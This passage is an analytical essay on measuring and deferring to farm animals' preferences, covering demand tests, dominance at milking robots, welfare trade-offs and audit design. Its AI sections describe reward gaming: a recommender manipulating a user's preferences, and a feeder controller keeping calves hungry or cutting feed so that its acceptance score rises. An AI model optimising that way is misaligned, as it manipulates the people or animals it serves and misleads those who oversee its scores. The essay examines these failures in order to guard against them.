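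### Demand tests in a mouse's home cage

Demand tests measure the strength of a preference more directly, and software can now run them without anyone handling the animals. Kahnau, Jaap and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the value of preferred goods based on consumer demand*, kept 12 female mice in a cage connected by a gate to a second cage that held all the drinks. The gate read a chip under each mouse's skin and let in one mouse at a time, so the others couldn't push her away while she worked for a drink.

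In one corner, a mouse had to poke a sensor with her nose to open the door to a drink, and the number of pokes required rose by one each day. Another corner always offered a second drink for a single poke. If a mouse didn't make the required number of pokes for two days in a row, the software gave her easy access to water elsewhere while the rest of the group carried on, so no mouse had to go thirsty to show how much she wanted a drink.

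The mice worked hardest to avoid quinine. When the drink that took fewer pokes contained it, 10 of the 12 mice were still working for plain water at 64 pokes, where the researchers stopped the run. The most persistent mice made up to 22 pokes for apple juice and 18 for almond milk. The paired choices gave the opposite order, but the difference is small and the two runs were about four months apart, so the reversal may be due to chance.

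Mice also made up to seven pokes for water when one poke in the next corner would have got them the same water. Kahnau and colleagues suggest that laboratory mice have so little to do that the work itself may be rewarding. They use seven pokes as a baseline and treat only work beyond it as evidence that a mouse wanted the drink. A farm that measured how hard cows work for something would need a similar baseline. It should also consider how long the work takes, since a visit requiring 64 pokes took only about four times as long as a visit requiring one.

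A calf feeder could run a gentler version of this test by keeping the normal ration freely available and making the calf wait slightly longer each day for any extra milk. The longest wait the calf accepted would indicate how much it wanted the extra milk, provided someone had also measured how long calves wait at a teat that gives nothing.

### Whether preferences are the right thing to look for

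AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the field relies too heavily on inferring and satisfying people's preferences. A preference is only a ranking of options and leaves out the reasons for it. People form preferences from their values as situations arise, and revise them later. Sometimes they neither prefer one option nor feel indifferent, as when someone must choose between a democracy where she risks severe poverty and a secure life without political freedom.

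Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, which the people concerned have negotiated and agreed on. Users' preferences would help the system apply those standards but would not be its ultimate target. They accept that inferring preferences works well enough for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people can easily weigh one consideration against another.

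Most of the criticism applies to cows too. What a cow wants depends on the weather, what she has tried and what else is available, so a single score for "pasture" would often be wrong. The allowance for narrow tasks also applies. Software could reasonably learn how a cow likes to use a brush, but it shouldn't use what it learns there to decide whether she goes outside.

The proposed remedy, negotiated standards, is harder to apply to animals. A cow has never stated any values and can't help negotiate the standards for a milking robot. People would have to negotiate for her, and on a farm some of them would profit from her milk. Gabriel's proposal to align AI with moral principles has the same problem.

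The lack of considered values behind an animal's preferences is at least as plausible a reason to give those preferences more weight as to give them less. Someone who overrides a person's choice can sometimes appeal to that person's own deeper values, as when they hide the cigarettes of a friend who has asked for help quitting. Nobody can justify overriding a cow's choice that way, so they have to point to her health or her feelings, or admit that they are acting for someone else.

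Researchers could also compare a system's choices with its stated values, which they can't do with animals. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, asked three of Anthropic's language models what they would like to talk about, then let them choose between rooms of messages on those and other subjects. Claude Opus 4 most often chose the subjects it had named, even when those rooms cost ten times as much as the cheapest one. Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the subjects it had named barely more often than chance when all the rooms were free.

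### What logs can show and what needs an experiment

A controller can learn a cow's habits from its logs alone. It can predict when she will come to the milking robot, detect that she is four hours later than usual, and estimate how often she will come if nothing changes. This may be enough to detect illness or plan the robot's schedule, and for those purposes it doesn't matter whether she comes for the feed or the milking.

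Logs sometimes record accidental experiments, such as when a feed hopper jams or the farm changes the minimum milking interval. These events can separate wants that usually go together, but other things often change at the same time. If a farm cuts the concentrate in May because the grass is growing, cows will visit the robot less often, but the reason may be the grass rather than the smaller ration.

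To find out why a cow comes to the robot, someone has to vary one thing deliberately. The robot already sets each cow's feed, so its software could randomly assign each cow one of two safe portions and compare their later visits. Each cow should keep the same portion for a week or more. If it changed at every visit, she couldn't know which portion she would get when deciding whether to get up, and her choices would reflect the average of the two.

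Other questions require a change to the barn. If a cow has never had a passage round the robot or a door to the pasture, adjusting the portions will not show what she would do with one.

Even with a well-designed trial, people have to decide which of the animal's actions to treat as mistakes. They also have to check her health, because a trial can show how much she wants more concentrate but not what it will do to her rumen.

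## Whose choice counts when interests conflict

Suppose a controller had exact information about what every animal on a farm wanted. It would still have to decide which cow to let in when two wanted the same milking stall, whether to give a steer more grain than his stomach could handle, and how long to leave a cow unmilked while the farm lost milk.

### Cows who give way to other cows

A low-ranking cow will give up good food to avoid a dominant one. In *Dairy cows trade-off feed quality with proximity to a dominant individual*, Rioja-Lang, Roberts and colleagues (2009) taught cows that one bin colour meant good feed and another meant poorer feed. They then put the bins in the two arms of a Y-maze, with a dominant cow eating the good feed. Most low-ranking cows went to the other arm and ate the poorer feed alone.

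In *Dairy cow feeding space requirements assessed in a Y-maze choice test* (2012), the group then tested twelve low-ranking cows, varying the amount of space at the good feed. The good feed was a sweet concentrate pellet, and the poorer one was a mix of barley and soy.

| Feeding space per cow | Chose poorer feed, alone | Chose each equally often | Chose better feed, beside the dominant cow |
|---|---|---|---|
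| 0.30 m | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.45 m | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.60 m | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.75 m | 5 | 2 | 5 |

More room helped, but five of the 12 ate alone even with the most room. British guidance at the time recommended 60 to 70 cm for a large cow, but allowed up to 75% less where feed was always available. That could leave 15 cm per cow, too little for all of them to eat at once.

Some of these cows may not have been choosing at all. They spent 61% of their time on the dominant cow's side of the pen, so she may have kept them from the bin. A feeder's log would record only that they ate barley and soy, and a controller might treat that as a preference.

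Rank affects the use of other machines too. Jago, Jackson and Woolford (2003) found that higher-ranking cows in a grazing herd of 41 made more milking visits to the robot. In *The effects of cow dominance on the use of a mechanical brush* (Foris, Lecorps and colleagues, 2021), cows that were dominant at the feeder also used the brush more, especially at busy feeding times. High- and low-ranking cows had similar numbers of fights at the brush, so it is unclear whether low-ranking cows were avoiding others or just wanted less brushing.

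A controller that counts visits would therefore favour dominant animals. Suppose two cows each want to visit a feed dispenser eight times a day. The dominant cow makes all eight visits, while the other gives up on five of hers because another cow is in the way. If the controller divided 5.5 kg of concentrate according to visits, the dominant cow would get 4 kg and the other 1.5 kg. With less feed to come for, the second cow might visit even less often, and the controller would then cut her share again.

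Measuring waiting time is better, but it can miss the same cows. In *Automated recording of waiting time in front of AMS*, Hofstra, Terlien and colleagues (2024) watched the queue on a Dutch farm with 110 cows and free traffic. Rank correlated only weakly with waiting time (−0.25). But the researchers calculated this from cows that reached the robot, and they noticed that the cows who gave up after more than 15 minutes were mainly low-ranking, so the true effect of rank is probably larger. Their software also records no wait for a cow who never gets in, because it uses location tags to work backwards from the moment a cow enters the robot.

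### Giving low-ranking cows a turn

Halachmi (2009), in *Simulating the hierarchical order and cow queue length*, tested an equal-access rule on a simulated herd, using data from 67 Israeli cows. On an ordinary day, the lowest-ranking cows waited 69 minutes, middle-ranking cows 10 minutes and dominant cows 3.5 minutes. On a crowded day, such as after the robot had stopped for a while, the lowest-ranking cows waited nearly seven hours. The rule, which barred every cow from a second milking until 80% of the herd had been milked, shortened the queue by an hour.

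The simulation assumed that the top tenth of cows push to the front and the bottom tenth wait for the queue to clear. It can therefore show how much waiting this behavior would cause, but not whether cows behave this way.

The rule needs no new equipment, but it depends on nearly every cow coming to be milked. In a herd of 67, if 14 cows stay in their cubicles, no cow gets a second milking. A farm would need to add a time limit, after which a cow can return regardless of the others. The rule also doesn't control who stands in the entrance, so a dominant cow can still block it after the robot refuses to milk her.

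Another option is to reserve certain hours for low-ranking cows, when the robot accepts no others. In the Wisconsin pen that Solano and colleagues filmed, cows made 12 to 15 visits an hour to the waiting area at the busiest times, around nine in the morning, four in the afternoon and ten at night, and five or fewer around noon and two in the morning. Reserving a busy hour would help low-ranking cows more than reserving a quiet one, which would give them little they don't already have. But dominant cows don't know the timetable and would still come during the busy hours.

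Barriers that stop cows from pushing in would probably do more than either rule, because they deal with the cause. Lactanet's *How long do cows wait to be milked* also recommends limiting the number of cows per robot. That helps every cow in the queue, but it is expensive because the farm must buy more robots or keep fewer cows.

### A steer's appetite and his stomach

An animal's choice can also conflict with its long-term health. In *Cattle are more motivated for a high-concentrate diet than Sudan grass hay*, Coon and Tucker (2024) studied steers on a fattening ration that was 72% corn. A diet like this can make the rumen too acidic, which may eventually cause liver abscesses and sore feet. A sensor inside each steer measured rumen acidity every ten minutes.

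The steers could eat as much of the ration as they liked. Some could also get a little hay, and others an extra helping of the ration, by pushing their muzzles against an electrified barrier. The researchers roughly doubled the current each day until a steer stopped pushing. On average, steers accepted up to 1,380 microamps for the extra ration and 469 for the hay. They took shocks for ration they could have eaten from the next bin without a shock, even though their rumens were already too acidic for about five hours a day.

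The comparison put hay at a disadvantage because the steers hardly knew it and the helping weighed only a tenth as much as the extra ration. Steers offered hay also tended to visit it more when their rumens were more acidic, so their appetites may have responded in part to the acidity. This fits earlier research described in *Domestic cattle (Bos taurus taurus) are motivated to obtain forage*, in which cattle with acidosis picked out longer pieces of feed. *How Dietary Diversity Enhances Hedonic and Eudaimonic Well-Being in Grazing Ruminants* goes further and suggests that cattle can limit acidosis themselves if they have a choice of feeds.

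Whether to override a steer who wants more grain depends on how likely and how serious the harm is. Suppose an extra helping would raise his welfare by one unit and a serious illness would lower it by 200. The controller should refuse if the helping raises his chance of that illness by more than 0.5 percentage points. Constable reports in *Grain Overload in Ruminants* that some cattle die after eating 10 kg of grain, while others that are used to it can eat 15 to 20 kg and become only moderately ill. The controller could therefore be justified in refusing extra grain to a newly arrived steer but not in refusing the same amount to one who has eaten grain for months.

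Letting a steer find out for himself is a good policy for cold rain but a bad one for the grain, because he may not learn from the illness. Serious signs usually appear six to eight hours after the meal, so he may not connect them with the grain, and death can follow within one to three days.

Refusing should still be a last resort. The farm could offer familiar hay beside the grain, or introduce the grain over two to three weeks, as Constable recommends. Protecting the rumen is also a weak reason to refuse a steer a second helping when its ordinary ration made the rumen acidic. The owner of a fattening farm may be happy to defer to the steer's appetite, because he is paid for growth.

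### Four rules for a cow who stays in her cubicle

When a cow goes unmilked, the conflict is partly between her and the people who live off her milk. Lakic, Wredle and colleagues (*Is there a special mechanism behind the changes*, 2009) skipped one milking for 29 Swedish cows, leaving 24 hours between milkings. The cows gave 19.5 kg at the next milking, down from about 23 kg over two normal milkings. The cell count in their afternoon milk rose from 47,000 to 118,000 per millilitre the next day and was still above normal when the study ended four days later. The researchers found no harm to milk quality.

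However, Kohler, Alsaaod and colleagues (2016), in *A single prolonged milking interval of 24 h compromises the well-being*, concluded that one 24-hour gap between milkings harms Holsteins' health and well-being. In *Response profiles of dairy cows to a single 24-h milking interval* (Charton, Larroque and colleagues, 2019), cows gave 25% less milk on average, but individual responses ranged from 22% more to 52% less. *Incomplete Milking in Early Lactation Does Not Affect Dairy Cows Resting Behaviors*, by contrast, cites studies in which cows milked once a day had healthier hooves than cows milked twice and lay down for just as long.

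Suppose a healthy cow is lying in her cubicle and won't go to the milking robot by herself today. The software has to decide when to send someone to fetch her. The table shows the welfare lost, in invented points. The farm's points represent how the lost milk affects the people who depend on it.

| Fetch her after | Cow: disturbance | Cow: udder discomfort and risk | Cow's total | Farm | Cow and farm |
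|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 13 hours | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 16 hours | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 24 hours | 0 | 9 | 9 | 12 | 21 |

Disturbance falls because she minds going less as her udder fills.

If the software **maximises summed welfare**, it fetches her after 13 hours, which loses the fewest points overall. This rule counts everyone's interests, but many tiny benefits can outweigh one large harm. If fetching her at 10 hours made milk slightly cheaper, and a thousand customers each gained a hundredth of a point, their ten points would outweigh everything she lost.

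**One rule gives priority to the worst off.** If the cow has a worse life than the farmer, the strictest version of this rule counts only her total, which leads to 16 hours. A milder version gives her points extra weight, and leads to 16 hours only if each of her points counts more than three times as much as one of the farm's. If the farmer were about to lose his home, the rule might favour him instead.

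**Minimum entitlements can limit the farm's choice.** For example, every healthy cow might be entitled to go 12 hours without being driven to milking, and to be milked within 18 hours. The 13-hour and 16-hour options would remain, and the farm could choose 13.

**One option is to let the owner's interests prevail within welfare law.** If the law forbids only the 24-hour gap, the farm picks 10 hours. A real owner might wait longer, because fetching cows takes work. The Brazilian farm waited at least 13 and a half hours before flagging a cow as late. Under this rule, a cow's interests matter only as far as the law or the owner's profit happens to protect them.

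Summing and entitlements both give 13 hours here, but they can give different answers when circumstances change. If the price of milk doubles and the farm's losses double with it, the combined totals become 6, 7, 12 and 33 points. Summing then gives 10 hours as the time to fetch her, which the entitlement still rules out.

### Why effort is not a common currency

Demand tests can't simply replace these invented points with measurements, because they don't show how much more one animal wants something than another does. Suppose Cow A will push a gate weighted up to 60 kg to reach pasture, and Cow B will push only up to 30 kg. Cow A may want the pasture twice as much, or she may be twice as strong. A cow stops pushing when the effort bothers her more than the pasture attracts her, so the weight measures her wish for pasture relative to her dislike of pushing. An auction has a similar problem,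 because a rich bidder can outbid a poor one who wants the painting more.

Comparing two wants in the same cow is safer than comparing wants between cows, since her strength is about the same in both tests. One could then express each cow's wants as a share of something she badly needs. If Cow A pushes 60 kg for pasture and 120 kg for food after a fast, and Cow B pushes 30 kg and 60 kg, pasture is worth half a meal to each. But this shows that they want pasture equally only if the meal matters equally to both.

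That assumption is reasonable for two healthy cows in the same herd but much weaker across species. A mouse's nose pokes, a steer's microamps and a cow's kilograms have no common unit, and 12 hours without food is far more serious for a mouse than for a cow. Even if both were equally close to starving, nobody would know whether their hunger felt equally bad.

The best-known attempt to compare species is Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates*, which covers 11 farmed species. A welfare range is roughly the difference between the best and worst an animal can feel, relative to a human's. The researchers reviewed 90 traits, then added debatable assumptions, including that welfare consists only of pleasure and pain. They estimated chickens' welfare range at about 33% of a human's, according to Faunalytics' *The Moral Weight Project Explained*.

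Estimates of animals' welfare ranges are very uncertain. Anima International, an animal advocacy organisation, reports a 90% interval for pigs of 0.005 to 1.031 times the human welfare range, with a median of 0.515. For shrimps, the interval is 0 to 1.149, with a median of 0.031. Anima International also mentions a separate estimate that a human's welfare range is anywhere from one to about 100,000 times a chicken's. Rethink Priorities calls its own figures placeholders, and Brobin (2026) argues in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project* that many people trust them too much.

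Cattle aren't among the 11 species, and an estimate for them could change the answer for the cow in her cubicle. The combined totals treated one of her points as equal to one of a person's. If hers count for less than two-thirds as much, the answer from adding the points changes from 13 hours to 10. The median estimate for pigs is below two-thirds, but the top of their range is well above it.

This is a good reason to start with minimum entitlements. People can set them using evidence about cows alone, such as when udders become painful, without deciding how a cow's pain compares with a farmer's income. Entitlements can still conflict. If the robot breaks down and the farm can't milk every cow within 18 hours, the cow in the most discomfort should go first. This brings back priority to the worst off, but only requires comparing cows with each other.

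### Ziesche on combining animal and human values

In *AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals*, Ziesche considers three ways for AI systems to combine conflicting values, including a top-down and a bottom-up approach. In the top-down approach, the AI respects a list of human and animal rights. Ziesche points out that people with very different values have agreed on universal human rights. In the bottom-up approach, the AI combines the views of individuals. Ziesche calls this more democratic but sees problems of practicality and fairness.

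The last is coherent extrapolated volition, AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that an AI would follow what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Ziesche suggests that an AI could work out animals' long-term values in the same way and override their short-term preferences, for example when they eat unhealthy food.

On a farm, the top-down approach is the most promising because it amounts to setting minimum entitlements. A bottom-up system would have to decide how many votes a cow gets. If each got one, a hundred cows would outvote the farmer on everything, and if the system counted visits as votes, dominant cows would outvote the rest. Extrapolation works for the steer and his grain, since he presumably wouldn't want to be ill. It is much less clear what a better-informed cow would think about supplying milk to people, and an AI that answered for her would be acting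 as her guardian.

Ziesche acknowledges that combining the values of humans and all animals is beyond the article's scope, and warns that a badly designed AI might end animals' suffering by painlessly killing them all. Anima International would set broad values, such as compassion for all sentient beings, and leave harder questions, such as how to weigh a pig against a shrimp, to more capable AI systems. It isn't confident about where to draw the line between the two. Meanwhile, farm software already has to decide when to fetch a cow.

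### How the three views would treat the cow

If the animal's own choice should normally decide, a few litres of milk don't justify driving a healthy cow out of her cubicle. Only serious harm would justify taking away an option. The 24-hour gap between milkings probably qualifies, so someone would fetch her after 16 hours.

A guardian who cared only about the cow would also choose 16 hours, because that wait has the fewest points of harm to her. The two views would lead to different decisions if her records showed past udder infections, and these raised the udder harm of a 16-hour wait from two points to four with all else unchanged. The guardian would then fetch the cow after 13 hours, while someone who gave authority to the cow's choice would leave her alone unless the added risk counted as serious.

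People who think that acceptance isn't consent, but that refusal still counts, would ask who benefits from fetching her. At 10 or 13 hours the farm does, and she would lose less by waiting, so they would let her refusal stand. At 16 hours she benefits, because she would lose seven more points by lying there until the next day than by being fetched.

Those who reject the whole arrangement would object to the farm's column because it counts the milk as the farm's from the start, so that the farm loses something whenever she isn't milked. Without that column, summing would also give 16 hours, and they would probably fetch her then.

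## How deference could be trained and audited

The milking robots and feeders described so far follow rules that a person set. A controller that learns would instead adjust its own settings to raise a score. A manufacturer who wanted it to respect animals might score it on the share of visits in which the animal accepts what the machine offers. That share would rise if the machine suited the animals better, but also if the controller closed the route around the robot, cut the ration so that animals arrived hungry, or marked reluctant cows for sale. Bach and colleagues raised the voluntary share of milkings by closing the free route, and software controlling the gates could find the same method by trial and error, without anyone intending it.

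### A feeder that learns to keep calves hungry

AI researchers have studied this hazard in systems that serve people. Most training methods assume that what a person wants stays fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its model, the system's actions can change a person's state of mind. The same action may score well in one state and badly in another, so someone has to decide which state's scores count.

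Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose AI system can either leave him alone or show him conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want them, so he rates the first one −100. But it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, two rounds total zero and three total +100. Over any period longer than two rounds, the system does best by converting him. They argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective.

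A milk feeder could get a similar result through hunger. Suppose its software scores each litre by how readily the calf comes to drink it, so that a litre earns one point if the calf is well fed and two if it is hungry. The software picks a daily ration of either eight litres or five and keeps to it. The calf starts out well fed, but on five litres a day it is hungry from the second day.

| Invented figures | 8 litres a day | 5 litres a day |
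|---|---|---|
| Points on day 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Points on each later day | 8 | 10 |
| Total after 2 days | 16 | 15 |
| Total after 3 days | 24 | 25 |
| Total after a week | 56 | 65 |
| Milk drunk in a week | 56 litres | 35 litres |

Software that looks at least three days ahead picks the smaller ration, and its log then shows calves that are keener on the feeder than before. A calf would never pick the smaller ration, because it rates eight litres above five whether it is well fed (8 points against 5) or hungry (16 against 10). The software wrongly compares a hungry calf's ratings with a well-fed calf's, so five litres for a hungry calf (10 points) scores higher than eight litres for a well-fed one (8 points).

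This case is easy to fix by having the software rate every ration as a well-fed calf would. Limiting the software to planning a day or two ahead would also work here, but Carroll and colleagues show that this doesn't work in general. A short-sighted system will serve clickbait, because it gets a click at once and loses the user's trust only later. A controller that lured cows with too much concentrate would be making the same mistake.

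The problem is harder when the animal's preferences change. A heifer who grew up indoors may turn back at the pasture door, but after a month of grazing she may push a heavy gate to get out. If the software goes by her first preferences, it keeps the door shut and she never learns to like the field. Retraining the software every spring on new heifers won't help if they haven't been out either. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. If the software goes by her final preferences, it can do whatever makes her easiest to please, such as keeping her indoors until she stops trying the door.

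Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either allows unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. The most cautious one permits an action only if the person would rate it at least as highly as the system doing nothing, whatever state they were in. Even opening the pasture door could fail this test, because the heifer would later spend nights outside, which she rated below nights in the barn when she was inexperienced.

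Automated systems on farms also lack a natural "do nothing" option. People can usually manage without a recommender system, but a penned calf starves if its feeder does nothing.

### Limits on changing what an animal wants

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that AI systems, whatever their designers intend, will change what people want. They propose limiting the change instead of trying to prevent it. Their proposal is about people, but parts of it also apply to farms.

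They distinguish what the AI does from the structure it works within, which designers and institutions control. On a farm, the software opens the gate, but people decided to build only one gate. An audit that checked only the software's decisions would overlook how people designed the barn.

They also propose an influence budget. The auditor compares people's preferences under the system with what they would have been under some baseline. The gap may not exceed a set limit at any time, and the sum of the gaps may not exceed a larger limit. For example, an auditor could measure each week how long calves will wait for an extra litre of milk. Suppose calves with unlimited milk wait two minutes every week, while calves on a rationed feeder wait 2, 5, 9 and 12 minutes in successive weeks. The gaps are 0, 3, 7 and 10 minutes. If the limits are 5 minutes in any week and 15 in total, the feeder first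 breaks the weekly limit in week three, and it breaks the total limit in week four, when the gaps add up to 20 minutes.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. If the calves are compared with others that get the same small ration from a bucket, the gaps might all be zero, and a farm that wanted to pass would choose that comparison. Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline varies, and suggest that educational software might be compared with a human tutor. For calves, unlimited milk or suckling from a cow seems the fairest baseline, because neither depends on how much the farm wants to spend on milk.

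Some of their other limits work less well for animals. One depends on whether people would endorse, looking back, what happened to them, and nobody can ask a calf that. Another forbids a system from making people's factual errors worse. This seems too lenient, because the Dutch farmers who switched on the current in their moving fences only occasionally, to keep cows afraid of it, would arguably pass. They preserved a false expectation but didn't add to it. A more useful limit is that a system should keep an individual's options open when it is unsure what that individual wants. For a heifer at the pasture door, this means she can go through it in both directions.

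### What to train a controller on

Acceptance is the easiest target to use because the machine already logs most of it. It is also the worst target, for the reasons above, so a farm should use it only as a prompt to investigate.

A better target would be the preferences that animals show on a neutral menu, where the options are equally easy to reach and the feed is the same with or without milking. A farm could run a trial with this menu and train the controller to give each animal what it chose. If somebody else ran the trial, the controller would gain nothing by rigging the everyday menu. But no menu is neutral for an animal that has known only one of the options, and a steer will choose too much grain from any menu that includes it. If the trial is repeated and the controller's score depends on the next one, the controller can also spend the months in between making the animals easier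 to satisfy. Scoring it only on the first trial would prevent this, but would again lock the heifer into her early choices.

The third possibility is to train the controller on welfare that someone else measures, with the animal's refusal as a hard limit. The controller would try to improve health and comfort, but it couldn't go ahead with a procedure that the animal refused, unless stopping would seriously harm her. The limit has to be hard because if overriding a refusal only subtracted two points from the controller's score, the controller would do it whenever it predicted a gain of three.

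This target can also fail, because the controller will neglect whatever the welfare score leaves out. The controller can also reduce refusals without making anything more acceptable to the cows, for instance by taking away the feed of any cow who backs out. It may never record a refusal from a cow who stays away because she remembers a shock, so the limit has to cover staying away as well as backing out.

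Even so, the third target is probably the best of these, because an auditor can look for each of its failures. The neutral menu is more useful as a check than as a target, because training doesn't reward a controller for manipulating a test that never affects its score.

### An audit in six steps

This kind of audit would test whether animals still accept a machine when the pressures on them are gone. Most of the steps have been tried somewhere, but mainly by researchers.

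| Step | What the auditor does | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Log menus and refusals | Records which routes were open, what each option offered, every refused visit and every cow fetched | Farms log refusals, often in scattered files. Logging the menu is a proposal. |
| Vary incentives at random | Draws lots to give each cow one of two safe portions for a week or more | Researchers have compared portions. Routine random trials are a proposal. |
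| Remove the lure | Takes the feed out of the robot, or offers the same feed elsewhere | Research trials |
| Provide a real exit | Opens a free route to feed and rest, and fetches cows only for their health | Free-traffic farms have the route. Before-and-after comparisons come from research. |
| Compare with health | Has someone independent check feet, udders and body condition | Vets do this on commercial farms, and some farms add cameras. |
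| Examine animals that left | Traces every animal that started on the machine and asks why it went | Researchers have interviewed farmers about this. A full count is a proposal. |

The health checks should start before anyone removes the lure, because without it some cows will come to be milked too rarely. The auditor should also set the pass mark in advance. For example, a farm might lose the right to call its milking voluntary if more than half of its cows stop coming once the same feed is available elsewhere.

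A trial on one farm can detect only large effects. If an auditor splits 60 cows into two groups of 30, and the standard deviation between cows is 0.8 milkings a day, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 milkings a day. It would almost certainly miss a difference as small as the 0.05 between the two rations in the Belgian pasture trial. The effect of removing the feed completely should be much easier to detect, since feed more than tripled the milkings of Prescott's high-yielding cows.

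A cow has no real exit if a dominant cow blocks the free route or the farm sells any cow who uses it. The auditor should therefore calculate the voluntary share from all the cows that ever started on the robot, including those that left. Cattle keepers in Britain and the EU already have to report animals that move on or off their farms, so an auditor with access to those records could find out where a cow went. To find out why she left, the auditor would have to ask the farmer, and preferably the vet too.

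### Cameras on 46 British dairy farms

Health monitoring is the part of the audit closest to ordinary practice. FarmingUK's *AI welfare cameras rolled out across 46 M&S dairy farms* (2026) reports that the retailer Marks and Spencer is introducing AI monitoring on every farm that supplies its own-brand milk. CattleEye's system films the cows indoors, using cameras already in the dairy parlours. Software builds a profile of each cow from how she moves, how fat or thin she is, how long she lies down and feeds, and how she interacts with others, and it produces a "cow comfort score". Independent vets still inspect the cows in person, and Farmers Weekly's *M&S rolls out AI cattle monitoring across milk pool* adds that the cameras give farmers daily information between those visits.

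According to M&S, farmers in the trials used the results to change individual cows' bedding to suit their size and shape, adjust feeding schedules so that cows spent less time standing, and alter some stalls. The farms were responding, in a modest way, to what their cows did, since a cow who lay down too little could get a better bed.

The public evidence is thin, though. M&S reports that the algorithm performs as well as a trained welfare assessor, but its announcement gives no figures for this or for how the cows fared before and after the changes. FarmingUK points out that M&S hasn't disclosed how many cows the system will cover or whether farmers will have to pay for it. The measures are ambiguous by themselves, because a cow may lie down longer when her bed is comfortable or when her feet hurt. Cameras that film cows only indoors can't show whether those cows would rather be outside.

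A more basic objection is that software for detecting pain in farm animals may serve the farming industry's interests better than the animals'. Leonie Bossert, an ethicist at the University of Vienna, and a colleague give this warning in a 2026 journal article quoted in Sentient Media's feature *AI Is Coming to Factory Farms*. They also argue that the causes of most pain on farms are already known, including disease, poor housing and painful routine procedures, so the money should go towards preventing it. Jeff Sebo, whose account of animal agency supports letting animals' choices decide, tells Sentient Media that producers could use the technology to market a harmful system as kind to animals.

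The way companies promote the cameras gives some support to this criticism. FoodBev, a trade publication, describes an earlier scheme on 30 farms supplying the supermarket Sainsbury's. The AI suggests additions such as brushes and advises farmers on helping cows lie down for longer, which may give them healthier legs and produce more milk from the same feed. Cows benefit from healthy legs whatever the farmer's motive, but a scheme that pays for itself through milk gives nobody a reason to record changes that would help cows and reduce milk production, such as opening the pasture at night. The health measurements for the audit should come from someone who sells neither the milk nor the cameras.

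### Language models that decide for animals

Large language models now act as agents that search, buy and book for people, and many of their decisions affect animals that the user never mentions. Early tests looked at what the models wrote. *The Case for Animal-Friendly AI* (Ghose, Tse and colleagues, 2024) put 24 kinds of question about 17 animals to GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both now long out of date, and asked for answers from eight points of view, such as utilitarianism and the animal's own perspective. GPT-4 then scored each answer from 0 to 100 for consideration of the animal. The top of the scale stood for the animal's own perspective, which the model guessed without any observation of animals.

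A model can write considerately about animals and still act without consideration for them. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from five families as travel agents that could spend a user's money. Each model had tools to search for experiences, read the details, check availability and buy tickets. The user asked for something exciting in a particular place and didn't mention animals. In Seville, the model could choose among seven real options, including a bullfight, a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls, and a flamenco show.

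The 13 scenarios covered rides, races, fights, captive shows, marine parks and a bear attraction. The researchers made four versions of each, changing the prices, ratings or order of the options, and ran every version three times, which gave 156 results per model. An agent that picked at random would score 65%, the average share of options that avoided exploiting animals.

None of the models beat that. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest with 64.7%, and the other nine scored between 19% and 40%. The researchers then changed only the description of the company the agent worked for, from a neutral booking service to a travel company that cares about "the people, animals, and places" its trips affect. Every model improved by 17 to 77 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 94%, while GPT-4.1 reached only 54%.

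The low scores don't prove that the models disregard animals. Brazilek and colleagues wrote the harmful option to be the closest match to the user's request, so an agent that only tried to give users what they asked for would often choose it. A human travel agent might do the same, but the study has no human scores for comparison. It also counts a refusal to buy anything as a success, so some failures to complete the task may have raised the scores slightly. The effect of the company description is more informative, because the options and requests stayed the same. It shows that the models could avoid the harmful options when their instructions gave them a reason to, though they may have been obeying those instructions more than showing concern for animals.

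Anima International describes a similar gap. A team that its author managed found that most current models call animal welfare important when asked directly. The models differ most in whether they maintain that view when animal welfare conflicts with something else or the user pushes back.

These benchmarks measure concern for animals, not deference to them, because the bulls' and camels' choices play no part in the booking. A test of deference would put an agent in charge of a calf feeder, ask it to reduce the milk bill, and give it a log showing that the calves already come back twenty times a day for milk they don't get. The test would record whether the agent cuts the ration anyway and whether it tells the farmer about the log.

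### Training on principles or on cases

One way to improve such agents is to train them on a principle, such as that animals' welfare matters even when it conflicts with what the user wants. Another is to reward good decisions in many specific situations. Anima International sees an advantage in the second approach, because people who disagree about principles can often agree about a specific case, such as that a company's purchasing agent should pay a reasonable amount more for higher-welfare eggs. The model then has to infer the principle from the cases.

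But training on cases needs thousands or millions of them, and in practice only AI can write that many. Somebody has to tell the AI what the cases should teach, so the principles are still needed. Anima International also doubts that a model trained on familiar cases would handle unfamiliar ones well.

The travel benchmark supports that doubt. Averaged over the ten models, the agents avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. They did better on activities whose public discussion focuses more on animal welfare, with a correlation of 0.58, though this is a rough estimate from only 13 scenarios. The models seem to have learned which attractions are controversial without applying the same concern to similar ones. Brazilek and colleagues also cite research in which training on documents improved models' conduct both in conversation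 and as agents, while ordinary training on conversations carried over less well.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the document the company uses to shape its models' values, generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, and explains the rules it does include. This is sensible for an agent that answers all sorts of questions. But a farm controller has a narrower job, and its owner benefits when it overrides the animal, so it should have a firm rule about animals' refusals, with cases to teach it what a refusal looks like in a cow, a calf or a sow.

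### What the law and the laboratories' rules require

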